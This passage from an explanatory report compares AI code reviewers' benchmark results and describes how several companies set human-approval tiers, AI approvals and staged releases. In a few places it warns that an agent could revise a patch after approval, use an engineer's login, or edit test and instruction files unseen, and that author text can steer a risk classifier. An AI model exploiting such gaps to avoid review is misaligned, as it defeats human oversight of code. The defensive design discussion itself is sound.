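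One way to raise precision is to run several reviewers and publish only the findings that enough of them share. The Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (Song [송], 2026) gives GitHub's example of a change to a cache of product data. All three reviewers found that the code passed seconds to a cache that expects milliseconds. Two found that renaming a product left the old name in the cache. One wrongly warned that the program would crash if a product didn't exist, a case that a file outside the patch already handled.

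| Votes needed to publish | Findings published | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Both real bugs and the false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Both real bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | One real bug | 100% | 50% |

Two votes is the right threshold here, but on another patch the only reviewer to flag a problem may be correct. GitHub's more expensive settings therefore use another agent to check each finding, and it can open files outside the patch. In this example, that agent could have found the code that handles missing products and dropped the false alarm, however many reviewers had raised it. GitHub found that checking findings this way gave better comments than voting, but it takes longer and costs more.

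### How many faults AI reviewers find

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early OpenAI test of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To create training material, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote the comments that a good reviewer should make. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

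That result still supports having a person check an AI reviewer's findings, but the code reviewed consisted of answers to chat requests rather than changes to a large codebase. Tests from 2026 use real pull requests, and in most of these tests the AI reviewers miss more than half of the faults.

| Test | Faults to find | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c-CRAB, March | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |
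| LangChain's ReviewBench, July | 64 issues that trusted reviewers had raised in one company's code | About 30% |
| GitHub's ReviewBench, October leaderboard | Confirmed issues in open-source changes | 26% |
| CR-Bench-v2, November | Bugs that developers later had to fix | About 33% |
| GitHub's ReviewBench, December report | Critical bugs only, at $3 a review | 66.2% |

These figures measure different things. c-CRAB, from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), and the LangChain test both start from comments by people. LangChain makes tools for building agents, and its benchmark happens to have the same name as GitHub's. Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, describes an issue from the LangChain benchmark in which a database query fetched and deleted an item by its number without checking which customer owned it. To object, a reviewer has to know the project's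 rule about customers, which isn't in the changed lines.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on bugs from SWE-bench, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. Those pull requests were merged, so any human reviewers had missed the bugs. The best AI reviewers found a third of them, while Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Some models may have seen the later fixes in training, in which case their true detection rates would be lower.

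Together, these tests suggest that a good AI reviewer finds perhaps a third of the problems that human reviewers miss, but fewer than half of the problems they catch. These results support using an AI reviewer in addition to human reviewers, but not as a replacement for them.

GitHub's own benchmark is harder to interpret. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced it in October as a test built on 219 representative pull requests, with the list of real issues drawn from several sources. According to Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes and had queried the public leaderboard, the leading entry in October was the Balanced setting of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, with a recall of 26% and a precision of 87.8%.

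In December, GitHub assigned several reviewers to each of its settings and published results from live use. The figures below come from Pogorelec and the model names from Song.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | Four, all GPT-5.6 Luna | Three, all GPT-6.1 Sol | Eight, across three models |
| Filter | Voting | GPT-6 Astra checks findings | A further agent checks findings |
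| Issues caught, by GitHub's estimate | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median cost per review | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

About 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, a higher share than for Lite or Max. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests but Max on 30,000 internal reviews, so part of Max's lead in recall may come from the code it reviewed. Even if the figures are comparable, Max costs nearly seven times as much as Balanced for six more points of recall.

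Balanced's recall rose from 26% on the leaderboard to 61% in live use, and better reviewers probably explain only part of the increase. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in 1.4 million pull requests, so GitHub had to estimate the total. If that estimate leaves out faults that no reviewer noticed, the 61% figure is too high. The benchmark has a fixed list of faults, which makes its lower figure easier to trust, although the source for that figure is weaker.

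The difference matters most when the reviewer finds no faults. Suppose 10 of 100 patches have a serious fault, and the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the other 90.

```
recall 60%:  4 faulty and 72 sound patches get no comment   4 / 76 = 5% faulty
recall 30%:  7 faulty and 72 sound patches get no comment   7 / 79 = 9% faulty
```

If an AI reviewer has a recall of 60%, the risk that a patch is wrong halves when the reviewer flags no problems. At a recall of 30%, the risk hardly changes, so the absence of flags is a weak reason to skip reading the patch.

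### What changed after teams adopted them

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16% of the company's pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and that 54% did once its AI reviewer was running on nearly all of them. These figures measure how often pull requests get comments, and the rise is partly automatic because the tool's own comments count. A reviewer that made a plausible remark on every patch would bring the figure to 100%. The announcement doesn't include the number of faults that reached users before and after the tool was introduced.

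Engineers marked less than 1% of the Anthropic reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable with the 75% precision of GitHub's Balanced setting, because it misses any wrong comments that developers ignored without marking. GitHub has since let developers record why they are closing a comment (*Copilot code review*, 2026), which should produce better data if they use it.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the rates. In one, a one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. In another, while reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the reviewer noticed that adjacent code had an older bug that silently wiped stored encryption keys on every sync.

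In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied whether GitHub's Copilot reviewer saves maintainers work. Using data up to February 2026, they compared how work changed over time for 689 maintainers of open-source Python projects who began using the reviewer after its release in February 2025 and for 1,902 who didn't. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests, which is roughly a quarter more comments in total.

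The number of pull requests from people jumped in the first month, returned to its old level and then fell below that of the comparison group, while pull requests from automated accounts kept rising. People's pull requests also became smaller, touching about a third fewer files. Those that Copilot had reviewed merged slightly faster than pull requests without its review, but for automated accounts the rate of merging was 21.5% lower.

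This is weak evidence about coding agents, which made only 1.7% of the pull requests. Most of the automated accounts follow fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the AI reviewer, and some may have done so because their projects were getting busier, which would produce the same increase in work. Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed but not faults, so the extra comments could have been well worth reading. Still, the study undermines the assumption that an AI reviewer will save maintainers time.

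### When the same model writes and reviews

GitHub's case for using several reviewers starts from simple probability. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of two independent runs finds it is 84%, and with three runs it is 94%:

```
chance that at least one of n runs finds the fault = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Runs of the same model aren't independent, though, because some faults are hard for that model every time. The table shows how much this matters. In each row, a single run finds 60% of all faults on average.

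| What the reviewer is like | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every fault has a 60% chance of detection | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Half the faults have a 90% chance, half 30% | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| It always finds 60% of faults and never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

GitHub found that repeating a review with the same model helps less after the third run. Song reports that GitHub attributes this to training, which leaves each model unlikely to catch certain faults in code however many times it runs. Adding a second model helps if it misses different faults. At $3 a review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using only one of them.

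The gain of 4.9 points is modest and may be slightly overstated. As GitHub acknowledges, the mixed arrangements include the single-model ones as a special case, so the best mixed arrangement could not score lower than the best single-model one. Choosing the best of a larger set on the same 219 changes also makes it more likely that chance raised the top score. GitHub's Lite and Balanced settings still use one model for all their reviewers.

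This experiment compared combinations of reviewers and didn't vary which model had written the code. Self-review is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the faults left in an agent's patch are the ones it missed while writing and testing, not a random sample. A fresh conversation removes the agent's earlier reasoning but not the tendencies it learned in training. Xu and colleagues also cite research on hiring in which language models preferred machine-written résumés to human ones. If something similar happens with code, models may be too lenient with any agent's patch, and switching to another model wouldn't fully solve the problem.

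A direct test of whether models miss more faults in their own patches would have two models review faulty patches written by both, then compare each model's recall on its own patches with its recall on the other's. The test would need nearly 400 faults from each model to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Few teams have that many, but a vendor with millions of reviews could run it. Until someone does, using a reviewer from a different developer is a sensible precaution that needn't cost more.

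In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work. The survey's wording also leaves unclear whether the agent reviews in the same session, in a fresh one, or through a separate product by the same company. An example of the last is GitHub's reviewer, which has been able to review pull requests from GitHub's own coding agent automatically since August.

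In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms, but catching faults the tool missed depends on people reading the patch themselves. However, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail.

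### Configuring a reviewer

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In Hollon's first runs, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna tended to report a few obvious problems and stop. A new prompt gave it instructions to work out what the pull request changed, trace which other code depended on that, and check its findings against callers and tests. On 20 of the tasks, Luna then scored higher, with no new tools, than Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did with the original instructions. The larger models might also have improved with the new prompt, so this is evidence that the prompt helped, but not that Luna is a better reviewer than they are.

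Anthropic's reviewer reads a file of instructions called REVIEW.md, and the suggestions for it would suit most other tools:

- Define what counts as important for this codebase, such as leaking personal data or a database change that nobody can undo.
- Require a file and line number for any claim about how the code behaves, so that the reviewer can't infer it from a function's name.
- Limit minor comments to about five, and after the first round allow only important ones. Otherwise a small fix can go through round after round over style.
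- Leave out anything the automated checks already cover.

Teams also choose how often to run a review. If it runs after every update, reviewing a pull request that changes four times after opening costs $75 to $125 at Anthropic's average prices. Running a cheap review while the agent works and a thorough one just before the merge costs less, and the thorough review covers the version that will be merged. GitHub designed Lite and Max for those two uses.

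Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team can try it on the same planted faults and sound patches used to check its human reviewers. Because the tests miss those faults, the share that the AI reviewer catches directly estimates what it adds to the tests.

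## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Stopping a merge requires a review gate, because review comments from an AI or a colleague don't block it by themselves. A team has to decide in advance which changes need whose approval.

### How a gate is built

On GitHub, the usual tool is *branch protection*, a set of conditions that GitHub enforces before anyone can merge into a chosen branch, normally the one that holds the main code. *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency's standard for its developers, is a good checklist. Most of its mandatory settings close a particular loophole.

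| Setting | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| Every change needs a pull request and at least one approval | Someone pushes code straight into the main branch |
| New commits cancel earlier approvals | An agent revises the patch after a person has read it, and the old approval still counts |
| Someone else must approve the most recent push | A reviewer adds a last edit that nobody else reads |
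| Automated checks must pass | A patch merges while its tests are failing |
| The patch must be up to date with the main code | Two patches pass separately and fail together |
| Nobody may bypass the pull request | An administrator in a hurry skips all of the above |

A check blocks a merge only if the team has marked it as required. If a security scan runs on every pull request but isn't required, a pull request that visibly fails the scan can still be merged.

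UKHSA leaves review by code owners optional. A *code owner* is a person or team that the CODEOWNERS file lists as responsible for certain paths. If the team requires code owner review, GitHub blocks any change to those paths from being merged until an owner approves it. One line in the file could assign every change in the door panel's folder to the two engineers who know it. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which lets administrators require a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files across an organisation.

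Ownership by path works less well for agents' sweeping changes. tianpan.co's *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* (2026) argues that this approach relies on an unwritten understanding that people know whose code they are changing and have a reason to change it. A person's change usually involves one or two owners, but an automated edit to ten thousand files can require a hundred approvals and fill forty teams' queues. Owners who get many such requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

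### Keeping the author and the approver apart

*Separation of duties* means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. GitHub enforces this at the account level by preventing authors from approving their own pull requests. But when an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the engineer who assigned the task may be able to approve it without a second person being involved.

Anthropic warns in its training material that requiring a certain number of approvals doesn't ensure that a person approved the change, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review. It advises teams to require approval from code owners, give every path an owner, make sure the owners are people, and keep their credentials away from agents. An agent running in an engineer's terminal may be able to use the engineer's login.

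Exceptions to the gate need monitoring too, because frequent bypasses weaken even a strict gate. According to GitHub (2026), administrators can now give bypass rights to a single user without creating a team or role for the purpose. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a control that limits who can dismiss another person's review before a merge. The dashboard described in GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard* (2026) charts bypasses over time and lists the people who use them most.

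### What SOC 2 and SLSA ask for

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Criterion CC8.1 requires the supplier to authorise, document, test and approve changes, but it doesn't specify that a colleague must read each one.

The web hosting company Vercel relies on the view, set out in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, that compliance frameworks require a consistent process that an auditor can check, not specifically manual peer review. Its head of compliance worked on the process from the start. This is one company's view of its own obligations, and auditors also test whether a company follows its written policy. A firm whose policy promises a second reviewer for every change should therefore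 revise the policy before it merges changes without one.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing that nobody has tampered with a piece of software. Its source levels address code review, while its separate build levels concern records of how and from what source a program was built. The highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch. These can be the author and a reviewer, but if an agent is the author, two people have to review the change.

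Financial reporting rules can also constrain which changes are reviewed automatically. Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts, from automated review of its engineers' changes.

### Meta: eligibility by source and track record

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) determines which diffs can land without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe it as a funnel in which a diff has to pass every stage.

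1. **Source.** RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff. Some tools make purely mechanical edits, such as reordering imports, and give the same result every time. Meta vets such a tool once and then accepts its diffs without an AI review of each. If a language model generates the edits, every diff goes through the remaining stages.
2. **Track record.** Meta's coding agent works from *runbooks*, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of diffs. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which can reach 2,000 diffs for those with a good record.
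3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident and ranks it against others. Trusted runbooks may land diffs from the safest 50%, and other automated sources from the safest 20%. For diffs written by people, the default is the safest 5%.
4. **AI review.** A language model must classify every change in the diff as one of several safe kinds, such as added logging or formatting, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, disqualifies the diff.
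5. **Final checks.** The diff goes through conventional automated validation. Landing can also be delayed, which presumably leaves time for someone to object.

Because RADAR judges runbooks by their record, it can block a runbook with a history of reverts while allowing another that makes identical edits. This is reasonable if the record reflects something that the diff doesn't show, such as a poorly worded prompt. Meta also bars runbooks whose names contain words like "test", so that agents don't change testing code unsupervised.

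RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and landed over 331,000 of them. When Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, the share of diffs that RADAR approved rose to about 60%. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

Those ratios look like strong evidence that human review was unnecessary, but RADAR selects diffs because they are unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk score sorts diffs, in which flagging the riskiest 10% catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A short calculation shows how large a difference this produces by itself:

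```
riskiest 10% of diffs:   60% of incidents   60 / 10 = 6.0
other 90% of diffs:      40% of incidents   40 / 90 = 0.44
ratio of incident rates: 6.0 / 0.44 = 13.5
```

The flagged diffs would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest even if people reviewed both groups the same way. Besides the score, RADAR uses the track record, the AI review and several exclusions, so a ratio of 50 isn't surprising. The figures are consistent with automated review being harmless, but also with it letting through a few incidents that a person would have stopped.

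To separate the two, Meta could send a random share of eligible diffs to human reviewers and compare the results. With 25,000 diffs a day going through RADAR, it would have a usable answer quickly. The time savings have the same weakness, since median review time was 35% shorter for RADAR diffs than for human-reviewed ones, but people were reviewing the harder diffs.

### Vercel: two classes and a trial with stop rules

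Vercel's system is much simpler, and a small team could copy most of it. The company tried it on a codebase that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and gets over 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, a person had to approve every pull request. Reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment, and 18% of them in under five minutes.

A language model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. High risk covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low risk covers styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the diff and explain its reasoning before it gives the label. Fixed rules override the label by treating any change to 100 or more files as high risk and requiring a person's approval for any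 change to a path with a code owner.

The rollout had three phases. At first, the labels appeared only as an informational check, and Vercel spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Next, the agent posted its label and reasons on every pull request, with a link for engineers to report mistakes. In the third phase, it began approving low-risk pull requests. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded three times the usual 1.7%, if rollbacks of deployed versions exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it.

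| Low-risk pull requests | Merged | Reverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human review | 671 | 0 |
| Reviewed by a person | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

With 671 changes and no reverts, the true revert rate is probably below about 0.6%. That is good evidence that these changes were low-risk, but weaker evidence that review made no difference, because nobody assigned pull requests to the two groups at random. Authors could still ask for a review, and may have done so when they were less sure of the change. Two reverts are also too few to compare the groups. At the current rate, 671 unreviewed merges take only about three weeks, which leaves little time for slow-appearing faults to surface.

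Vercel's stop rule for reverts, an overall rate of 5.1%, would have allowed a large rise in reverts among unreviewed pull requests. If the 1.7% baseline covers all pull requests and the revert rate for reviewed ones didn't change, the rate for the unreviewed 58% would have had to rise from its normal level of well under 1% to roughly 6% before the rule applied. Vercel also had a 1% safety threshold for the unreviewed group, and a team copying the design should use that as the stop rule.

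One change during the trial, a new rule for redirecting visitors, caused an incident. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Vercel takes this as a sign that the classifier works, but the incident also shows that sending a change to a person is useful only if that person finds the fault.

Vercel's results are mixed. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours, down from 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but the share that people rubber-stamped barely changed, going from 12.4% to 11.9%. The rise in security concerns may be partly due to the warning the agent now posts on each high-risk change, which tells reviewers what to look for.

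The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so about one in 13 of these changes would merge unread unless it touched a protected path. Vercel also has the model default to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This seems unsafe when the fault is missing code. For example, a new page that doesn't check whether the user is logged in contains no suspicious line for the model to quote.

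### The Claude Code team: no, one or two approvers

The Claude Code team has three approval tiers, which require zero, one or two human approvers. Wang describes the steps for a typical change in October 2026. The agent runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context before anyone opens a pull request. The pull request then goes through the required checks, an AI code review and a separate AI security review, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then picks the approval tier. Changes to some paths always need a human approver. Finally, a *merge queue* reruns the checks on the latest main code with the patch applied.

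The team's stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Reverts and incidents must not increase, because the team reasons that time saved on review is wasted if people spend it repairing faults. The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request takes and how long the request waits for a person.

From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. The number of reverts stayed roughly the same, since twice as many merges at 60% of the old revert rate gives 1.2 times as many reverts. This is impressive for a team whose agent writes about 90% of the code. But the before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the models and reviewing agents were also improving, so it is unclear how much the tiers contributed or whether the share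 would have fallen further with more human review.

| | Meta | Vercel | Claude Code team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the tier | Source, record, risk score, AI review | Language model, plus fixed rules on size and path | Classifier, plus fixed paths |
| Outcomes | Automatic landing or human review | No approver or one | No approver, one or two |
| Main evidence | Lower revert and incident rates than other diffs | 0 of 671 reverted without review | Reverted share fell as merges doubled |
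| Main weakness | Compares safe diffs with risky ones | Authors could choose review; few reverts | No comparison group |

### Copilot and Claude as approvers

For most of 2026, teams that wanted an AI to approve changes had to build their own system. When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer in March, it said approving was "still a human call". By late November, both GitHub and Anthropic offered AI approval as a feature.

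GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the first version of this feature on September 1. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards the required approvals. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can submit one that does count. The feature is off by default, repository administrators can limit it to certain paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. Under rules like UKHSA's, where code-owner review is optional, turning the feature on could mean that Copilot's is the only approval a pull request receives.

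Anthropic followed on November 23 with Claude Ship, which combines its Code Review product with two agents that are still in beta. PR Steward repairs failing checks and responds to comments, and Claude Approvals applies a policy that the team writes in a file. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, each rule names some paths, the number of people they need (called *seats*) and whether Claude may approve. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main code, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it.

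Some of the defaults are surprising, and a team that copies an example policy could easily miss them, although Anthropic documents them all. The author can fill a seat without approving anything, so a one-seat policy doesn't require anyone else to look. With zero seats, a pull request written by a bot can merge without any person having seen it. Giving Claude permission to approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check in GitHub.

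Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, criticises the more permissive of the starter policies, in which one seat is enough once Claude's review passes. Approvals always wants a person for changes to the policy itself, CODEOWNERS and a few other files. The list leaves out AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the `.github` folder, which holds the automated checks. Under the starter policy, an author could change the agents' standing instructions or weaken the tests with nobody else looking. A rule like this one closes the gap:

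```
- purpose: "Files that steer agents or checks take two people."
  paths: ["AGENTS.md", "CLAUDE.md", ".mcp.json", ".github/**"]
  verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

Mawer also proposes that a classifier may add reviewers but never remove them. Anthropic's documentation warns that text written by a pull request's author can steer a classifier's answer. With this restriction, the worst a mistake or a trick can do is waste someone's time or leave the ordinary rule in place. Every change still starts at the level set by its path, so a team gives up some of the savings that Vercel gets from letting a model judge each diff, but that seems a good trade for a small team.

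Anthropic recommends starting Approvals in *observe mode*, where it posts its decisions without enforcing them, and turning on enforcement once those decisions match the reviewers' own. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* places Approvals last in the order of adoption, after Code Review and PR Steward. Agreement with the reviewers is a weak test if they approve half of all changes without reading them closely. Including some patches with deliberately added faults would make the test stronger.

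### The dispute over mandatory review

Vercel calls mandatory review "theater". It found that 52% of reviews had produced nothing, and concluded that automatic approval removed a safeguard that wasn't working. Wang similarly argues that whether a person read the code is a poor proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Vercel also distinguishes agreeing on what to build from verifying that it works, and argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification.

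The argument is strong for styling changes and documentation, but the 52% is weaker evidence than Vercel suggests. A careful reviewer has nothing to say about a correct patch, so a review without comments may have been thorough. Adams and colleagues note that authors keep to higher standards when they know that colleagues will examine the change, and a count of comments would not measure that benefit either. It is doubtful that agents' patches benefit in this way, though the engineer who submits one might check it more carefully.

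Objections from the other side are mostly about understanding and accountability. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, and mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Hardly anybody ever held a complete model of a large program, so the more serious worry is that nobody may understand a particular component well enough to repair it when the agent can't. Tracking reverts and incidents won't expose this gap until someone has to make such a repair.

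The Claude Code team assigns accountability by the principle "You land it, you own it". This works when a person merges the change, but it is harder to apply when one agent wrote the patch, another approved it and no person was involved, unless the team has named an owner for the component. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a stricter arrangement at the software company Tealium, which also sorts changes by risk but never lets the AI reviewer approve them and always has a person sign off. Having a person sign off on every change brings back the problem that Vercel started with, so this arrangement probably suits companies where the volume is still manageable.

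A third objection is that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) checked logs of 51 occasions when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of those occasions. That rate is high, but it comes from one programmer's own work, presumably on changes that seemed to deserve a second look. The result adds to the case for also using another AI company's model as a reviewer, especially on changes that no person will read.

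Much of the disagreement is about whether review matters more for finding faults or for building shared understanding. The evidence from Vercel suggests that no longer requiring review of routine changes lets few extra faults through, although a randomised comparison could still overturn this. None of the three companies has published a measurement of shared understanding. Vercel's engineers seem to value it somewhat, since 43% of low-risk pull requests still got a review that nobody required.

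### A tier table for a small firm

Suppose the firm that makes the door panel has eight engineers, a customer website with online payment, and about 200 pull requests a week, mostly from agents. The table below shows one way to set its review gate. Every tier requires passing automated checks and an AI review with no open serious findings.

| Tier | Changes | Approval needed | Pull requests a week |
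| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Help pages, translations, styling, new tests that leave existing ones alone | None, but a random one in ten goes to a person | 100 |
| 1 | Everything not listed in another tier | One person who neither wrote the change nor gave the agent the task | 84 |
| 2 | Door-light logic, login, payments, customer data, new outside libraries, database changes that nobody can undo | The code owner and one other person, on the same terms | 15 |
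| Rules | The tier list, CODEOWNERS, automated checks, test settings, instruction files for agents and AI reviewers | Both the head of engineering and the engineer responsible for security | 1 |

A change's paths and file types set its starting tier, and if several tiers match, the highest applies. A classifier can raise the tier but not lower it. The door patch, for example, changes two small numbers in a loop, and a model reading only the diff could well classify it as a routine fix, but its folder keeps it in tier 2. Tier 0 is an allowlist, so changes in a new, unclassified folder go to a reviewer by default.

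A patch's size can also raise its tier. Cortex cites a SmartBear study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which found that reviewers caught far fewer defects when they went beyond 200 to 400 lines in one sitting or read faster than about 500 lines an hour. SmartBear sells review software, but the limit is plausible. The firm could require agents to split any patch over 400 lines, and move the patch up a tier if it can't be split.

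A rough estimate of the reading time assumes 5 minutes for a tier 0 change, 20 for tier 1, and 40 for tier 2 or a change to the rules:

```
one approval for everything:  100 x 5 + 84 x 20 + 16 x 40      = 2,820 min = 47 hours
with the tiers:               10 x 5  + 84 x 20 + 16 x 2 x 40  = 3,010 min = 50 hours
```

The tiers take slightly more review time than a single rule for everyone, because skipping most of tier 0 saves 7.5 hours while the second approver on the riskiest changes adds nearly 11. In return, about 90 changes a week no longer wait for anybody, and reviewers can concentrate on changes where a mistake would let someone through an unlocked door. At just over six hours per engineer, the load is at the low end of what Newman and colleagues' respondents reported. If that is still too much, the better way to save time is to move well-understood kinds of change from tier 1 to tier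 0, one at a time.

Meta would make that move based on a 60-day record. A small firm can't rely on this for most kinds of change. A weekly library update, for example, would have only eight or nine merges in 60 days, too few to establish much. The sampled tier 0 reviews help because if people keep finding faults in a kind of change that would otherwise have merged unread, it belongs in tier 1. The firm can start as Vercel did, by labelling changes for the first few weeks without acting on the labels.

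The last row matters most, because anyone who can edit the rules can get around all the others. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a two-tier gate that treats its own classification script as high-risk, so a person must approve any change to what counts as risky. An agent may propose a rule change, since it might notice that a new folder has no owner, but it shouldn't be able to include one in an ordinary pull request. Osmani notes that Claude Code's `/ship` command does not commit changes to instruction files or anything in the `.claude` and `.github` folders, and leaves those to the user.

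| Decision | Who may make it |
| --- | --- |
| Move a kind of change to a stricter tier | Either of the two rule owners, at once |
| Move a kind of change to a looser tier | Both rule owners, after looking at the sampled reviews |
| Let an AI approval count, or widen the paths where it does | Both rule owners |
| Bypass the gate in an emergency | The engineer on call, through a separate account that alerts everyone |
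| Review what somebody merged by bypass | A different engineer, by the next working day |

UKHSA would forbid the emergency bypass altogether. But the firm has eight engineers and may have nobody awake to approve a repair at three in the morning, so a rule without exceptions would probably lead people to share passwords. For the same reason, the firm needs a named deputy for when a rule owner is away. The deputy should be a person, and only the two rule owners should be able to appoint them.

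## Releasing in stages and undoing mistakes

Some wrong patches will get past any review gate. A team can limit the damage after the merge by releasing the new version to a few users first and keeping a quick way to restore the old one.

### How a staged release works

1. The new code goes out switched off. A *feature flag* is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program runs, so the team can disable a faulty feature without building another version.
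2. The company's own staff use the feature for a few days.
3. The team turns it on for a small random share of users, often 1%. Engineers call this a *canary release*.
4. Monitoring software compares these users' error rates and waiting times with those of a *control group* that stays on the old version. Comparing with yesterday's figures would be less reliable, because errors also rise during a sale or when a bank's systems fail.
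5. If the new version does clearly worse, the software halts the release and puts everyone back on the old version. Otherwise the share grows in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and 100%.

A *rollback* puts the previous version back into service. It is usually faster than a revert, which takes effect only after another build and release.

### One faulty change at 1% of traffic

Suppose an online shop handles 1,000 checkouts a minute, of which 0.5% normally fail. An agent's patch to the code for saved cards raises the failure rate to 5%. The shop releases the patch to 1% of customers and will halt the release if four or more of their checkouts fail within ten minutes.

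```
checkouts in ten minutes:    1,000 x 1% x 10 = 100
failures, old version:       100 x 0.5% = 0.5
failures, new version:       100 x 5%   = 5
```

A sound version would break this rule by chance in about one in 570 ten-minute periods. The faulty one breaks it in 73% of periods, so the release will probably halt within 20 minutes. The next table compares this with releasing the patch to everyone, assuming a rollback takes ten minutes.

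| | Released to 1% | Released to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed checkouts per minute | 0.5 | 50 |
| Average time to detect the fault | About 14 minutes | Under a minute |
| Failures before detection | About 7 | Up to 50 |
| Failures during the rollback | 5 | 500 |

Monitoring detects a fault only after several failures, however many users have the new version. A small release therefore helps mostly by limiting the damage while the team undoes the change. The benefit is larger if an engineer has to wake up and do the rollback by hand.

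Small faults take much longer to detect. If the patch only doubled the failure rate to 1%, the ten-minute rule would take about nine hours on average to halt the release. A separate rule for longer periods helps, since a 1% failure rate would produce about 36 failures in six hours instead of the normal 18. If a shop with ten checkouts an hour sent 1% of them to the patched version, it would wait about ten hours for the first one, so it needs a larger first group and has to rely more on testing.

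False alarms also become more frequent as a team watches more measures. With 20 independent measures and rules like this one, a team would halt a sound release about every five hours, and engineers might start overriding the halts as readily as they approve permission prompts.

### Faults that staged release misses

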